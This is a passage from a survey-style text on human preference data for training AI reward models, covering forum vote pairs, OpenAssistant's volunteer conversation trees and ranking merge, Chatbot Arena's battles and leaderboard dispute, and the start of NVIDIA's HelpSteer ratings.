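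Wang and colleagues also found that pairs one or two votes apart were about as useful for training as pairs more than ten votes apart. This seems to contradict SHP's advice to filter by score ratio, but SHP's creators predicted votes on the same forum, while Wang and colleagues used outside benchmarks and counted the difference in votes instead of the ratio. Filtering by score ratio is probably worthwhile for predicting Reddit votes, and less clearly so for training a general reward model.

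### What else votes measure

Earlier votes also influence later ones. In 2013 Lev Muchnik, Sean Taylor and Sinan Aral published an experiment on 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit. As *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes it, they randomly gave some comments an artificial upvote when they were posted, gave others a downvote, and left the rest alone. The next person to see a comment with the artificial upvote was 32% more likely to vote it up, according to MIT News, and these comments ended up with average ratings 25% higher. The artificial downvotes had no lasting negative effect, because other readers corrected them.

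The timestamp rule corrects only for extra time on the page. A later comment that gets a quick upvote benefits from this herding just as an earlier one would. Forums also tend to show high-scoring replies first, so a few lucky votes can bring a late comment more readers than an early one had. A minimum score ratio of 2 leaves some room for error, since the average effect in the experiment was 25%, but the effect on some comments will have been much larger.

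Herding may be weaker on technical forums. The experiment, which didn't cover Stack Exchange, found herding for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for IT or economics.

The rule could itself add a bias. The chosen comment is always the later one, so its author could read earlier comments and correct, add to or mock them. A model trained on the two comments without the thread may learn to prefer replies that sound like follow-ups to earlier comments.

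Votes can also reward entertainment over usefulness. In one SHP-2 pair, from Stack Exchange's site for academics, an anonymous reviewer asks how to respond if an author asks, "did you review my paper?" The first answer is that it's fine to tell the truth, and it mentions a referee whom two authors later thanked by name. The second, posted more than six hours later, is an anecdote about the physicist who refereed a paper by Einstein. The anecdote won by 5 votes to 2, so it is the chosen reply. It is the better story, but the first answer is more useful to someone deciding what to say. The pair would also pass the suggested filter, since its vote ratio is 2.5.

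One pair is weak evidence, but *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) points the same way on a larger scale. It trained a reward model on about 400,000 Reddit comments to predict which would score well, then used it to train six language models. All six got better at recognizing humour, by at most three percentage points. When the training used ordinary chat prompts, all six also scored worse on a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. With Reddit prompts, three scored worse on that test and three scored better. The loss of truthfulness is therefore less consistent than the paper's summary suggests, but the chat-prompt result is hard to attribute to exposure to Reddit text, because that training included none.

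The same experiment gives some idea of how much a score depends on things other than the comment. When Scott and Roberts also gave the reward model each comment's subreddit and posting time, its predictions of the votes improved by 3–4%. The added information taught it nothing about what makes a good reply, however, and the language models trained with this reward model behaved worse on several tests.

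Votes also leave out some comparisons that a reward model needs. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) reports that a model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes ranked irrelevant answers above answers backed by relevant evidence. This is unsurprising, since both answers in a forum pair respond to the same question and the training data therefore has few examples of an off-topic answer losing. The Qwen team's results suggest that enough data reduces the problem.

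Communities also differ in what they reward. A blunt correction might do well among engineers and badly in a support group. *PrefPalette* (2025) models this variation, using 10,000 pairs from each of 680 subreddits to learn how much each community values qualities such as supportiveness. SHP records the subreddit for every pair, so its users could do something similar, but a reward model trained on all the subreddits together learns a mix of preferences that doesn't match any actual community's.

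Finally, voters select themselves by using the forum, opening the thread and caring enough to vote. They far outnumber the few dozen regular workers behind most of HH-RLHF, so one person's taste is less likely to dominate. But according to SHP's documentation, Reddit users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. There are no demographic figures for individual subreddits, so nobody can reweight the votes to represent a wider public.

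### Upvotes as a judge of creative writing

These problems matter less where popularity with readers is close to what researchers want to measure. Short stories are a good candidate because they have no correct answer, and a joke or a twist can be a merit. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where people post stories in response to a shared prompt. It has 2,480 test pairs of stories posted since 2023 and 43,827 training pairs of older stories.

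The researchers kept SHP's rule that the higher-scoring story must be the later one, and added a minimum vote count, which SHP's ratio lacks. Each story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the gap in upvotes had to be at least a quarter of the winner's total. After this filtering, the longer story still won in 65% of pairs. They then removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often at each size of gap, so that a model couldn't do well just by preferring longer stories.

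To test these filters, they trained small reward models on less carefully selected data. Without the timestamp rule, accuracy levelled off at 65%, even with 395,000 pairs. With the rule but without length balancing, it levelled off at 70% with more than a million pairs, and the model strongly favoured longer stories. Training on the fully filtered set gave higher accuracy than either, with a fraction of the data. This is good evidence that the filters matter, but it's partly circular because the test pairs went through the same filters. A model trained on similar pairs had an advantage whether or not the filters had made the labels more accurate.

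The best reward models trained on the full set agreed with the votes 78% of the time. The strongest general-purpose model the team tried, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73% without special training. When the researchers read 50 of the pairs, they found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, while losing ones tended to be dry or confusing. Bad grammar usually didn't explain why a story lost.

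*LLUMI* (2026) uses votes to train a model that drafts supportive replies to people posting in Reddit's mental-health communities, with 4,390 pairs. Some pairs rank the two top-rated human comments above a reply written by the model, which no reader had voted on. A second round of training uses evaluations from people. Spangher and colleagues collected 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts, combining votes on jokes, stories and Stack Exchange answers with decisions by editors and prize juries. They compared models trained directly on the texts with models that could use only written criteria and automatic checks. The written criteria fell furthest short on community votes, which suggests that much of what a crowd likes is hard to put into instructions for annotators.

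Fein and colleagues also tested whether other readers share the taste of Reddit voters. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then showed the ones their reward model ranked best and worst to 46 paid readers in the US and UK. The readers chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time. That is better than chance, but the best and worst of 64 stories ought to be easy to tell apart. Part of the shortfall may be because the reward model was trained on stories by people and was scoring stories by language models. Paid readers and r/WritingPrompts voters may also like different stories.

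## How OpenAssistant volunteers wrote and ranked conversations

OpenAssistant's volunteers knew from the start that they were building a dataset, unlike the Reddit and Stack Exchange users whose posts and votes researchers later turned into training data. Between January and April 2023, more than 13,500 volunteers wrote both sides of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, checked one another's messages and ranked competing replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting dataset, OASST1, which the project released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

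LAION, an association for open-source AI, ran the project, which aimed to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. Hahn writes in *OpenAssistant* that the developer Andreas Köpf and the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher were its driving forces.

### Conversation trees

A conversation tree starts from one prompt. Volunteers playing the assistant write different replies to it, volunteers playing the user write follow-ups to those replies, and the two roles keep alternating. Any path from the opening prompt to a later message is one conversation. Other volunteers rank the assistant replies to the same message from best to worst.

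In an example from OpenAssistant's documentation, a user asks why we can't divide by 0, and two replies explain why. These form a preference pair because they answer the same message. Someone responds to the second reply by saying that maths is confusing and bringing up irrational numbers. Only one reply explains those, so it can't be part of a preference pair until there is another reply to the same message.

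An OpenAssistant conversation tree can continue from any reply, whereas an HH-RLHF conversation continued only from the reply the worker had picked. Volunteers also didn't have to finish whole conversations, so the project lost little when people stopped contributing. The drawback is that the people ranking replies were mostly judging answers to someone else's question, while Anthropic's workers had asked the question themselves.

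### From prompt to finished tree

Reviewers first checked each new prompt, and prompts that failed review went no further. The project changed its settings over time, but under the last ones Kilcher and colleagues list, a prompt needed three reviews and an acceptance score of 0.6, which presumably means two of the three reviewers had to approve it.

Writing prompts was so popular that approved prompts entered a lottery, and only a limited number of conversation trees could grow at once. Volunteers wrote replies, reviews and rankings for each growing tree. The final settings had a target of nine messages per tree, with at most five levels and two replies to any message. Each reply needed three reviews, and each set of replies to the same message needed three rankings. Moderators could halt a tree by hand, and the website halted one automatically if more than 25 people skipped replying to one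 of its messages.

OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* shows where all the trees had got to by November 2023:

| State | Trees |
|---|---|
| Waiting in the prompt lottery | 44,550 |
| Complete | 13,854 |
| Prompt under review | 4,319 |
| Growing | 3,102 |
| Halted by a moderator | 3,089 |
| Stopped for low quality | 1,708 |
| Waiting for final rankings | 20 |

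### Tasks, points and moderation

Volunteers could choose a task or let the website pick one. There were five kinds:

- writing an opening prompt
- replying as the user, for example with a follow-up question or a change of direction
- replying as the assistant, which often required some research
- labelling a message as spam or as breaking a rule, and rating qualities such as helpfulness, creativity and politeness on a five-point scale
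- ranking the assistant's replies by dragging them into order.

OpenAssistant gave its volunteers several pages of rules, whereas Bai's team had let workers decide what "helpful" meant. Rankers were to put accuracy and helpfulness first, so a correct answer ranked above an admission of ignorance, which ranked above a wrong answer. They were to mark down replies that lacked necessary warnings, and to ignore length and their own beliefs. The rankings are therefore meant to record how well a reply follows the rules, which may differ from how much the ranker liked it. The guidelines asked for concise replies, but the box for writing them had a progress bar to encourage longer ones.

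Volunteers earned points instead of pay. They earned more for replying as the assistant than for writing a prompt, and much of the reward came later, if other volunteers ranked the reply highly. They could lose points for spam or unpopular answers. Volunteers rose through levels and competed on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. The system probably encouraged careful answers, but it also rewarded people for guessing what other volunteers would like.

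The moderators had their own leaderboard, the Trollboard, which ranked users by the complaints and negative labels they had received. It helped a small team find the worst offenders among thousands of volunteers. As a check, Kilcher and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity detector over 74,781 messages. Its average score for sexually explicit content was 1.39% for deleted messages and 0.18% for those kept. Deleted messages still scored low on average, probably because moderators also deleted messages for other reasons, such as factual errors, and deleting a message removed every reply beneath it.

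It was harder to stop volunteers from pasting in ChatGPT's answers to collect points. The project forbade this, banned people it caught and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some pasted answers must have gone undetected, so an unknown share of the "human-written" replies came from ChatGPT.

### Merging several people's rankings

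To combine several volunteers' rankings into one order, the project used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987. It works in three steps:

1. For every two replies, count how many people ranked each above the other.
2. Sort the winning results from strongest to weakest.
3. Accept the results in that order, skipping any that would contradict the ones already accepted.

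In the paper's example, two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three volunteers put A and B above C, so the method accepts those results first. It then accepts A over B, which two of the three volunteers preferred, and the final order is A, B, C.

The third step matters only when the majority preferences form a cycle, as when three volunteers rank the replies A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B.

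| Result | Votes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 5 to 2 | Accept |
| B over C | 5 to 2 | Accept |
| C over A | 4 to 3 | Skip, because A is already above C |

The final order is again A, B, C. Preference pairs made from it will include one in which A is chosen over C, although four of the seven volunteers preferred C to A.

Such cases must have been rare, because the project usually had far fewer than seven rankings to merge. When three volunteers rank three replies, a circle is possible only if every result is 2 to 1. There is then no weakest result to skip, so the order depends on how the software breaks ties. If people ranked at random, this would happen one time in 18. The last settings allowed at most two replies, and with two the method is a majority vote.

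The files give only each reply's final rank, so researchers can't tell a unanimous ranking from a split one. Each message has an ID for its author but none for the people who ranked it, so researchers can measure how much one person wrote, which is impossible with HH-RLHF, but not how much one person ranked.

### What the first release contains

OASST1 has 161,443 messages in 66,497 trees, along with 461,292 quality ratings. Much less of it is useful as preference data, because more than three-quarters of the trees (52,159) are single prompts that were never drawn in the lottery. Kilcher and colleagues count 10,968 trees as complete, with 92,365 messages. The cleaned version, without spam and deleted messages, has 10,364 trees and 88,838 messages.

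On the day of the release, Kilcher's (2023) *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!* advertised over 600,000 human-generated data points. The human messages and quality ratings add up to about that many, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of comparisons.

Models wrote 8,576 of the messages, and the files mark these as synthetic. The sample message in the documentation came from one of the project's early models.

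English accounts for 45% of the messages, Spanish for 27%, and the other 33 languages for 29%. The project began among English-speaking open-source developers, and well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning then publicized it. Kilcher and colleagues thank one of them, Carlos Santana. Message counts in the other languages also reflect who heard about the project more than how many people speak each language. For example, there are 947 messages in Basque and 666 in Arabic.

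### Who the volunteers were

The only demographic information comes from 270 people who answered a survey on the project's Discord server. Of these, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Kilcher and colleagues at one point give these as figures for the annotators in general, but the respondents were only about 2% of the volunteers, and the most active people were the most likely to answer. The share of men among all volunteers could be somewhat different, but the survey would have to be enormously biased to produce this result from a balanced group.

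About 62% of respondents found the tasks enjoyable, and 41% found them repetitive. Over 95% were glad to have taken part.

A small number of volunteers contributed a large share of the data, as with Anthropic's paid workers. The paper shows this in a chart but doesn't state the exact share. Because anyone could take part, OpenAssistant drew far more people than Anthropic had hired, but its dataset still wasn't representative of the public, or even of the volunteers.

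### What the project trained on it

Kilcher and colleagues trained chat models from three families of openly available models, Pythia, LLaMA and Falcon. They did some of the training only on example conversations, and some with a reward model and RLHF. Their two 30-billion-parameter LLaMA models show how little the rankings added:

| Test | Trained on examples | Trained with RLHF | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
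|---|---|---|---|
| Language tests, average score | 68.0 | 68.5 | not given |
| Chat quality, Elo rating from AI judges | 979 | 1,068 | 1,110 |
| OpenAI Evals, a mixed set of tasks | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval, a test of writing code | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

RLHF improved the chat rating but made the model worse at writing code, whereas InstructGPT had improved more uniformly. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that this was partly because OpenAI's annotators had ranked replies from the model in training, while OpenAssistant's had mostly ranked replies by people. Such off-policy data contained little information about the mistakes the model itself tended to make. The team planned to test this explanation by collecting rankings of its own models' replies.

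The Pythia model's score on the language tests barely changed after training on the dataset, going from 60.33 to 60.28, so the paper's claim that this training consistently improved models on those tests is slightly too strong.

### Examples more than preferences

The rankings were useful for selecting good conversations for models to imitate. The best-known example is Guanaco, a family of chat models from *QLoRA* (2023), a paper on training large models with much less memory. *QLoRA* kept only the top-ranked reply at each level of a conversation tree, which left 9,209 conversations, and trained LLaMA models to imitate them, without using a reward model or reinforcement learning.

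GPT-4 then scored the models' answers to 80 prompts. The largest Guanaco, with 65 billion parameters, got 99.3% of ChatGPT's score. The 33-billion-parameter version got 97.8%, and OpenAssistant's RLHF model of the same size got 94.9%. The margins of error were over four points, so Guanaco wasn't clearly better, but it did at least as well with a much simpler training method. On a larger set of 953 prompts from OASST1, GPT-4 scored ChatGPT very slightly higher than the largest Guanaco.

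In the same experiment, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the chosen replies in HH-RLHF got 62.5% of ChatGPT's score. The Guanaco model of the same size got 90.4%, though its OpenAssistant training set had only about one-seventeenth as many examples. A good OpenAssistant reply was worth imitating because a person had researched and written it, whereas many of the chosen replies in HH-RLHF are poor.

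Other users have also ignored the rankings. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst* turns the trees into multi-turn conversations for training, and *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) keeps only 22,079 English user prompts. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) does use the rankings, making preference pairs from the ranked replies to English opening prompts. These cases are too few to show exactly how often the rankings are ignored, but the pattern fits their origin. Kilcher and colleagues were already collecting them for quality control and for selecting parts of the data, and trained reward models on them because they were available.

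### OASST2 and the end of the project

The second and final release, OASST2, has data up to 5 November 2023. It contains 208,584 messages in 70,642 trees, of which 13,854 are complete and hold 135,174 messages. English and Spanish make up 64% of all messages, down from 71%. The documentation's statistics list 4,376 deleted messages in the file of complete trees, although the file is described as having none, so it is worth filtering on the field that marks deletions.

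The first three months of collection produced about 161,000 messages, and the next seven added only about 47,000. Volunteers supplied the labels for free, but a few organizers still had to check them. On 24 October 2023 Kilcher announced in a video that the project was closing. According to Willison's *OpenAssistant is Completed*, Kilcher declared victory because other teams had used the dataset in training, but said that running the servers and moderation teams took more effort than the project could justify.

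Some supporters took it badly. In a thread on the project's GitHub page titled *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, JuliaBonita accused the leaders of failing to explain what was happening. Someone, apparently from the team, replied that all the founders had other obligations and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to take over.

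## How Chatbot Arena collects votes between unnamed models

Contributing to Chatbot Arena takes much less work than contributing to OpenAssistant, whose volunteers wrote, checked and ranked replies under several pages of rules. Visitors to Chatbot Arena chat with AI models for free and press a button to say which of two replies they prefer. LMSYS, a research organization, launched the site in April 2023 to rank models. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. By February 2026 it had more than five million votes, about 30 times the number of comparisons in HH-RLHF.

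### A battle from prompt to vote

The site calls each comparison a battle. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the steps:

1. The user types any prompt.
2. The site picks two models and shows their replies side by side, without the models' names.
3. The user votes for one reply, or presses "tie" or "both are bad". Anyone who can't decide yet can keep chatting with both models first.
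4. The site reveals the names.

Hiding the names stops people from voting based on a model's reputation. Models sometimes reveal their identity, so the team uses keywords to filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker.

To rank the models, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model. A reward model gives each reply its own score, but Arena gives each model a single score for all its replies. It uses the scale familiar from chess ratings, where RA and RB are the two models' scores:

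P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(RA − RB)/400))

A 100-point lead gives a model a 64% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives it odds of ten to one.

Chiang's team had the site pair models of similar strength more often, because the result of a lopsided match is already clear. In their simulation, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate the models' win rates as precisely as random pairing did with 6,800. This is efficient for ranking, but it gives anyone training a reward model more close calls, where labels are least reliable.

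### No instructions, no pay and unknown voters

Arena gives its voters no guidance on how to judge replies, whereas Anthropic gave its paid workers only a little. Chiang and colleagues thought it would be hard to make so many people follow one grading standard, so they asked only which reply was better. The resulting label doesn't show whether a voter checked the facts or rewarded a joke.

As in HH-RLHF, the person voting also wrote the prompt and knows what kind of answer would help. Arena's voters have no quota to fill, so they have less reason to rush. But they can vote carelessly without losing pay, and nobody knows their age, country or expertise.

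Because users write their own prompts, the subjects vary widely. Chiang's team sorted the prompts into 600 topics, and the largest made up only 1% of the total. They still expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers trying out new models, and the content of the prompts is consistent with that. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that one release of 33,000 conversations has dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out questions about long documents.

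Visitors didn't need to register in the early years, so the site told voters apart by their network addresses. One person could appear as several voters, and people sharing a connection could appear as one. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) counted 491,867 voter IDs behind about 1.8 million votes, an average of fewer than four each. The most active 1% of IDs cast 22% of the votes in their main sample, which is far less concentrated than the paid work behind HH-RLHF.

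### What the site has released

| Release | When people voted | Size | Models | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena Conversations | April–June 2023 | 33,000 | 20 | Conversations and votes |
| MT-Bench human judgments | 2023 | 3,300 | 6 | Expert comparisons on 80 set questions |
| Kaggle competition set | Before May 2024 | Over 55,000 | Over 70 | Conversations and votes |
| Vote log | April 2023–August 2024 | 1,799,991 | 129 | Votes without conversations |
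| Arena 100K | Between April 2023 and January 2025 | About 100,000 | Not given | Conversations and votes |
| Search Arena | By mid-2025 | 24,000 | Not given | Votes on models that search the web |
| Arena 140K | 17 April–25 July 2025 | About 140,000 | 53 | Conversations and votes |

The first data release came three months after the launch. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, each record contains the two models' names, both conversations, the vote, an anonymous voter ID, the language, the time and two sets of tags for harmful content. The voter ID, which HH-RLHF lacks, lets researchers limit the influence of people who voted many times. The conversations came from 13,383 users in 96 languages.

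LMSYS published a smaller set, the MT-Bench judgments, alongside the Arena data. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced its 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects from roleplay to mathematics. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. Each person judged answers to at least 20 randomly chosen questions. Some comparisons therefore have several judges, whereas an ordinary Arena battle has only one, so researchers can measure how often the judges agreed.

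The Kaggle set was for a contest to predict which reply a user would choose. LMSYS (2024) offered $100,000 in prizes and held back another 25,000 conversations to score the entries. According to Singh and colleagues, the fields in the 100K set include the date of each battle and tags for its language and category.

LMArena released the 140K set with more detail about each vote. It includes a session number, the vote's place in that session, the full conversation history, topic tags, and counts of length and formatting, which help adjust for the effect of style on votes. The list of key fields doesn't include a voter ID.

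People who download a repackaged copy should check how it treats ties. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, which lists 128,287 items, codes a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and either a loss or a "both are bad" vote as 0. Training on those numbers would treat a rejection of both replies as a preference for one of them. In the 2023–24 vote log, 17.0% of votes were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties, so about 64% of votes yield a preference pair.

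LMSYS-Chat-1M has no preference labels, though its million conversations make it look like the largest release. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected them between April and August 2023 from both battles and ordinary chats with a single model. Nearly half are with Vicuna-13B, because a Vicuna model was the site's default. The team had votes for some of the conversations and used them to pick 39,000 replies by open models for training another model. That model scored 5.86 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 6.03 for one trained on replies from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. As with HH-RLHF, the preferred replies weren't always good examples to copy.

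LMArena's *SearchArena* collection holds the web-search votes, in an early set of 7,000 rows and a later one of 24,000. In November 2025 the site launched Arena Expert, which ranks models using only the hardest prompts from expert users, according to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*. In April 2026 Arena published the complete history of its leaderboards, which contains scores but no votes or conversations. No headline on Arena's research page from November 2025 to October 2026 announces a new set of text votes, so the 140K set appears to be the latest large one.

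### Voting that continues after the first vote

On 27 May 2025 the site officially launched a new interface, which changed what a row of data represents. After a vote, the user can ask a follow-up question in the same conversation, and the site picks two new models to answer it. Both receive the winning reply as part of the conversation history. If the user chose "tie" or "both are bad", each new model receives the earlier reply from its own side of the screen.

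Suppose a user asks for a packing list for Iceland, prefers the list on the left, and then asks for a version that fits in hand luggage. Two new models each shorten the left-hand list, which neither of them wrote. If the user had called the first round a tie, one new model would have shortened the left-hand list and the other the right-hand one.

LMArena calls a vote's place in its session the evaluation order. About 70% of votes are the first in their session, and the longest session in the data has 118 votes. The leaderboard counts every vote. Including the later ones lowers the scores of o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and every Gemini model, and raises those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.

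This may be partly because models do better when continuing text like their own. The performance of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped much less on second votes when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. The same check on OpenAI's models gave mixed results, so this can't be the full explanation. Users who continue may also want different things from those who stop after one vote, and a follow-up is often a different kind of task from an opening question.

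### Training on rows that depend on one another

If the 70% figure holds for the whole 140K release, its rows come from only about 98,000 sessions. LMArena used only first votes from the new interface when describing the range of prompts, so that long sessions wouldn't dominate. Someone training a reward model should take similar care:

- **Split by session.** All the rows from a session belong in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a test row can contain a prompt and winning reply that the model has already seen in training.
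- **Limit each session's weight.** The simplest way is to keep only first votes. Another is to divide each row's weight by the number of rows in its session, so that the session with 118 votes counts as much as a session with one.
- **Include the whole history.** A request to "make it shorter" means nothing without the text it refers to.
- **Check that both replies answer the same conversation.** The reward-model and DPO losses both assume that the two replies share a prompt. After a tie, the new models see different histories. The histories also diverge when a user chats for several turns before voting, because each model continues from its own earlier replies.
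- **Measure uncertainty by session.** Resampling whole sessions gives honest error bars, while resampling single rows makes the results look more certain than they are.

The last two points matter less for the older releases, where most battles had one prompt and one vote. Battles in Chiang and colleagues' data averaged 1.3 turns.

Different users also send the same prompts. Singh's team examined 197,217 single-turn prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere, the AI company where several of them work. Removing duplicates shrank the sample by about 20% on average, and 7.3% of December 2024's prompts reappeared word for word in January. Arena removes duplicates from the data it publishes, but searching for near-copies before splitting the data is still worthwhile.

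### How reliable the votes are

Chiang's team checked the votes by having Berkeley graduate students judge some of the battles again. Each of these battles was between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models. The students didn't know which model had written which reply, and spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine.

| Who agreed with whom | Against Llama 2 13B | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
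|---|---|---|
| Arena voter and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Arena voter and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues took these figures as evidence of decent quality, and attributed most of the disagreement between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors. The figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because GPT-4 Turbo was usually the better model. In its battles with Llama 2, Arena voters preferred it 81.2% of the time and expert 1 preferred it 89.4% of the time. If those rates leave out ties, two people choosing at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time, slightly more often than the voters and expert 1 did. Agreement in all the other comparisons was above chance, though in some only modestly. The test shows that voters can usually spot the much stronger model, but it provides little evidence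 about whether they judge individual replies well.

In the MT-Bench judgments, two experts who both picked a winner for first-turn answers chose the same one 81% of the time, or 63% with ties included. When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning, and they were willing to change their minds in 34% of cases, so many of their choices were evidently not firm. GPT-4 and ordinary Arena voters agreed 87% of the time when both picked a winner, slightly more often than two experts did, though on different questions.

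Deliberately bad or mindless voting is harder to measure. Chiang's team built a test that compares a user's votes with everyone else's on the same pairs of models. They tried it on 25 users who had sent junk, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 normal users. At the stricter of two settings, the test caught 13 of the junk users and wrongly flagged one normal user. The 12 it missed had sent junk only some of the time.

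Voters have also become harder to please. Chen and colleagues looked only at battles between models that never change, such as dated versions of GPT-4. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. In 14 pairs with plenty of votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The increase also appeared among voters whose IDs stayed active for at least a month, so new voters can't account for all of it. Harder prompts didn't seem to explain it either, based on the tags in the log.

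Preferences were steadier, and the stronger model's average share of decisive votes didn't change during 2024. Preference pairs from different months are therefore reasonably safe to combine, at least within that year. "Both are bad" labels are less safe to combine, because a reply that passed in 2023 might have failed a year later.

### The dispute over private tests and access to data

Arena's leaderboard became important enough that companies had good reason to target it. In April 2025, Singh and colleagues argued, after studying two million battles and 243 models, that the site had made this too easy for a few companies. Some of the team work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, which they disclose in the paper.

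Singh's team first objected to private testing, in which a company could enter several unreleased versions of a model under codenames, see how people voted, and publish only the best one. For the first three months of 2025, the team counted 27 such versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic labs.

Picking the best of many scores can reward real differences between versions, but it can also reward luck, because every score has some random error. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points above a single entry, enough to win 57% of battles against it. A summary box in the same paper still gives 100 points from 10 versions. When they tested this on the real site, two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and two different versions of a larger one scored 1,059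 and 1,097.

Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect would disappear as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error.

For its estimate, Singh's team simulated versions that differed in quality, while *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on Arena's side of the dispute, describes a simulation of identical versions. Arena is probably right that the gain from luck alone is small and fades with fresh votes. But choosing from 27 versions that really differ could bring a larger and lasting gain. Arena doesn't deny this, and says that helping companies find the version people like best is good. That is a fair defence if the votes measure quality, but less so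 if they partly measure charm. Whatever the votes measure, a company with one entry is at a disadvantage against a company with 27.

The second complaint was about unequal access to data. A company that serves its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it, so it learns more about what users ask when its model appears in more battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

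Arena objected that the paper undercounted open models, which made up 40.9% by Arena's figures. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the totals but disagree about whether the split is fair. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that big labs happen to have more of them. It also says that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine that year.

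Singh's team then tested how much Arena data helps by training three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on sets of examples that were 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. The copies' win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. Arena objected that the result doesn't directly measure human votes, because an AI model judges ArenaHard. That is correct, though ArenaHard's rankings are close to those from human votes. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data teaches a model to do well on Arena-like prompts, but the copies' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, didn't improve.

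In response to the criticism, Arena promised to state openly that every developer can test several versions, and to mark retired models clearly. Singh's team had found 205 models that the site had almost stopped showing, but the site officially listed only 47 as retired. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena said it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. It did not agree to the paper's first recommendation, to publish every private score. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the site's operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences.

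### A company with mostly private votes

Arena is now a business that sells what it learns from the votes. In September 2025 it launched a paid evaluation service for AI developers and other companies. By June 2026 its revenue was running at $100 million a year, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). In October it raised $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

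Most of the votes remain private. The releases that pair Arena votes with conversations contain at most about 350,000 distinct rows, or 7% of the five million votes Arena had by February 2026, and that share will have fallen since. The log without conversations covers about a third of the five million, but it can't be used to train a reward model because it lacks the replies.

Arena itself can use much more data. In February 2026 it released Max, a system built on its five million votes that sends each prompt to the model most likely to answer it well. In October it described training image generators on another five million votes. Arena also tells users, in LMArena's *Learn how your votes power transparent AI progress*, that it shares some of their feedback with model developers.

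## How HelpSteer moved from attribute ratings to explained comparisons

A Chatbot Arena vote records which reply someone preferred, but not why. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets record more of the judgment. For the first one, paid annotators scored each reply on five qualities. For later ones, they also compared replies, said how much better the preferred one was, and wrote down their reasons.

### Five scores for each reply

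*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that some replies in OpenAssistant's data were wrong, incoherent or too long. Models trained on the data also did poorly on tasks with a long reference text, such as summarizing a document, perhaps because volunteers had found those tasks unappealing. The team therefore collected 10,459 prompts, weighted towards the neglected tasks, and had a 43-billion-parameter model write four replies to each. After quality checks, 37,120 replies remained.

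Annotators gave every reply a score from 0 to 4 on each of five attributes:

- **Helpfulness:** how useful the reply is overall.
- **Correctness:** whether it is free of mistakes and covers everything the prompt asked for.
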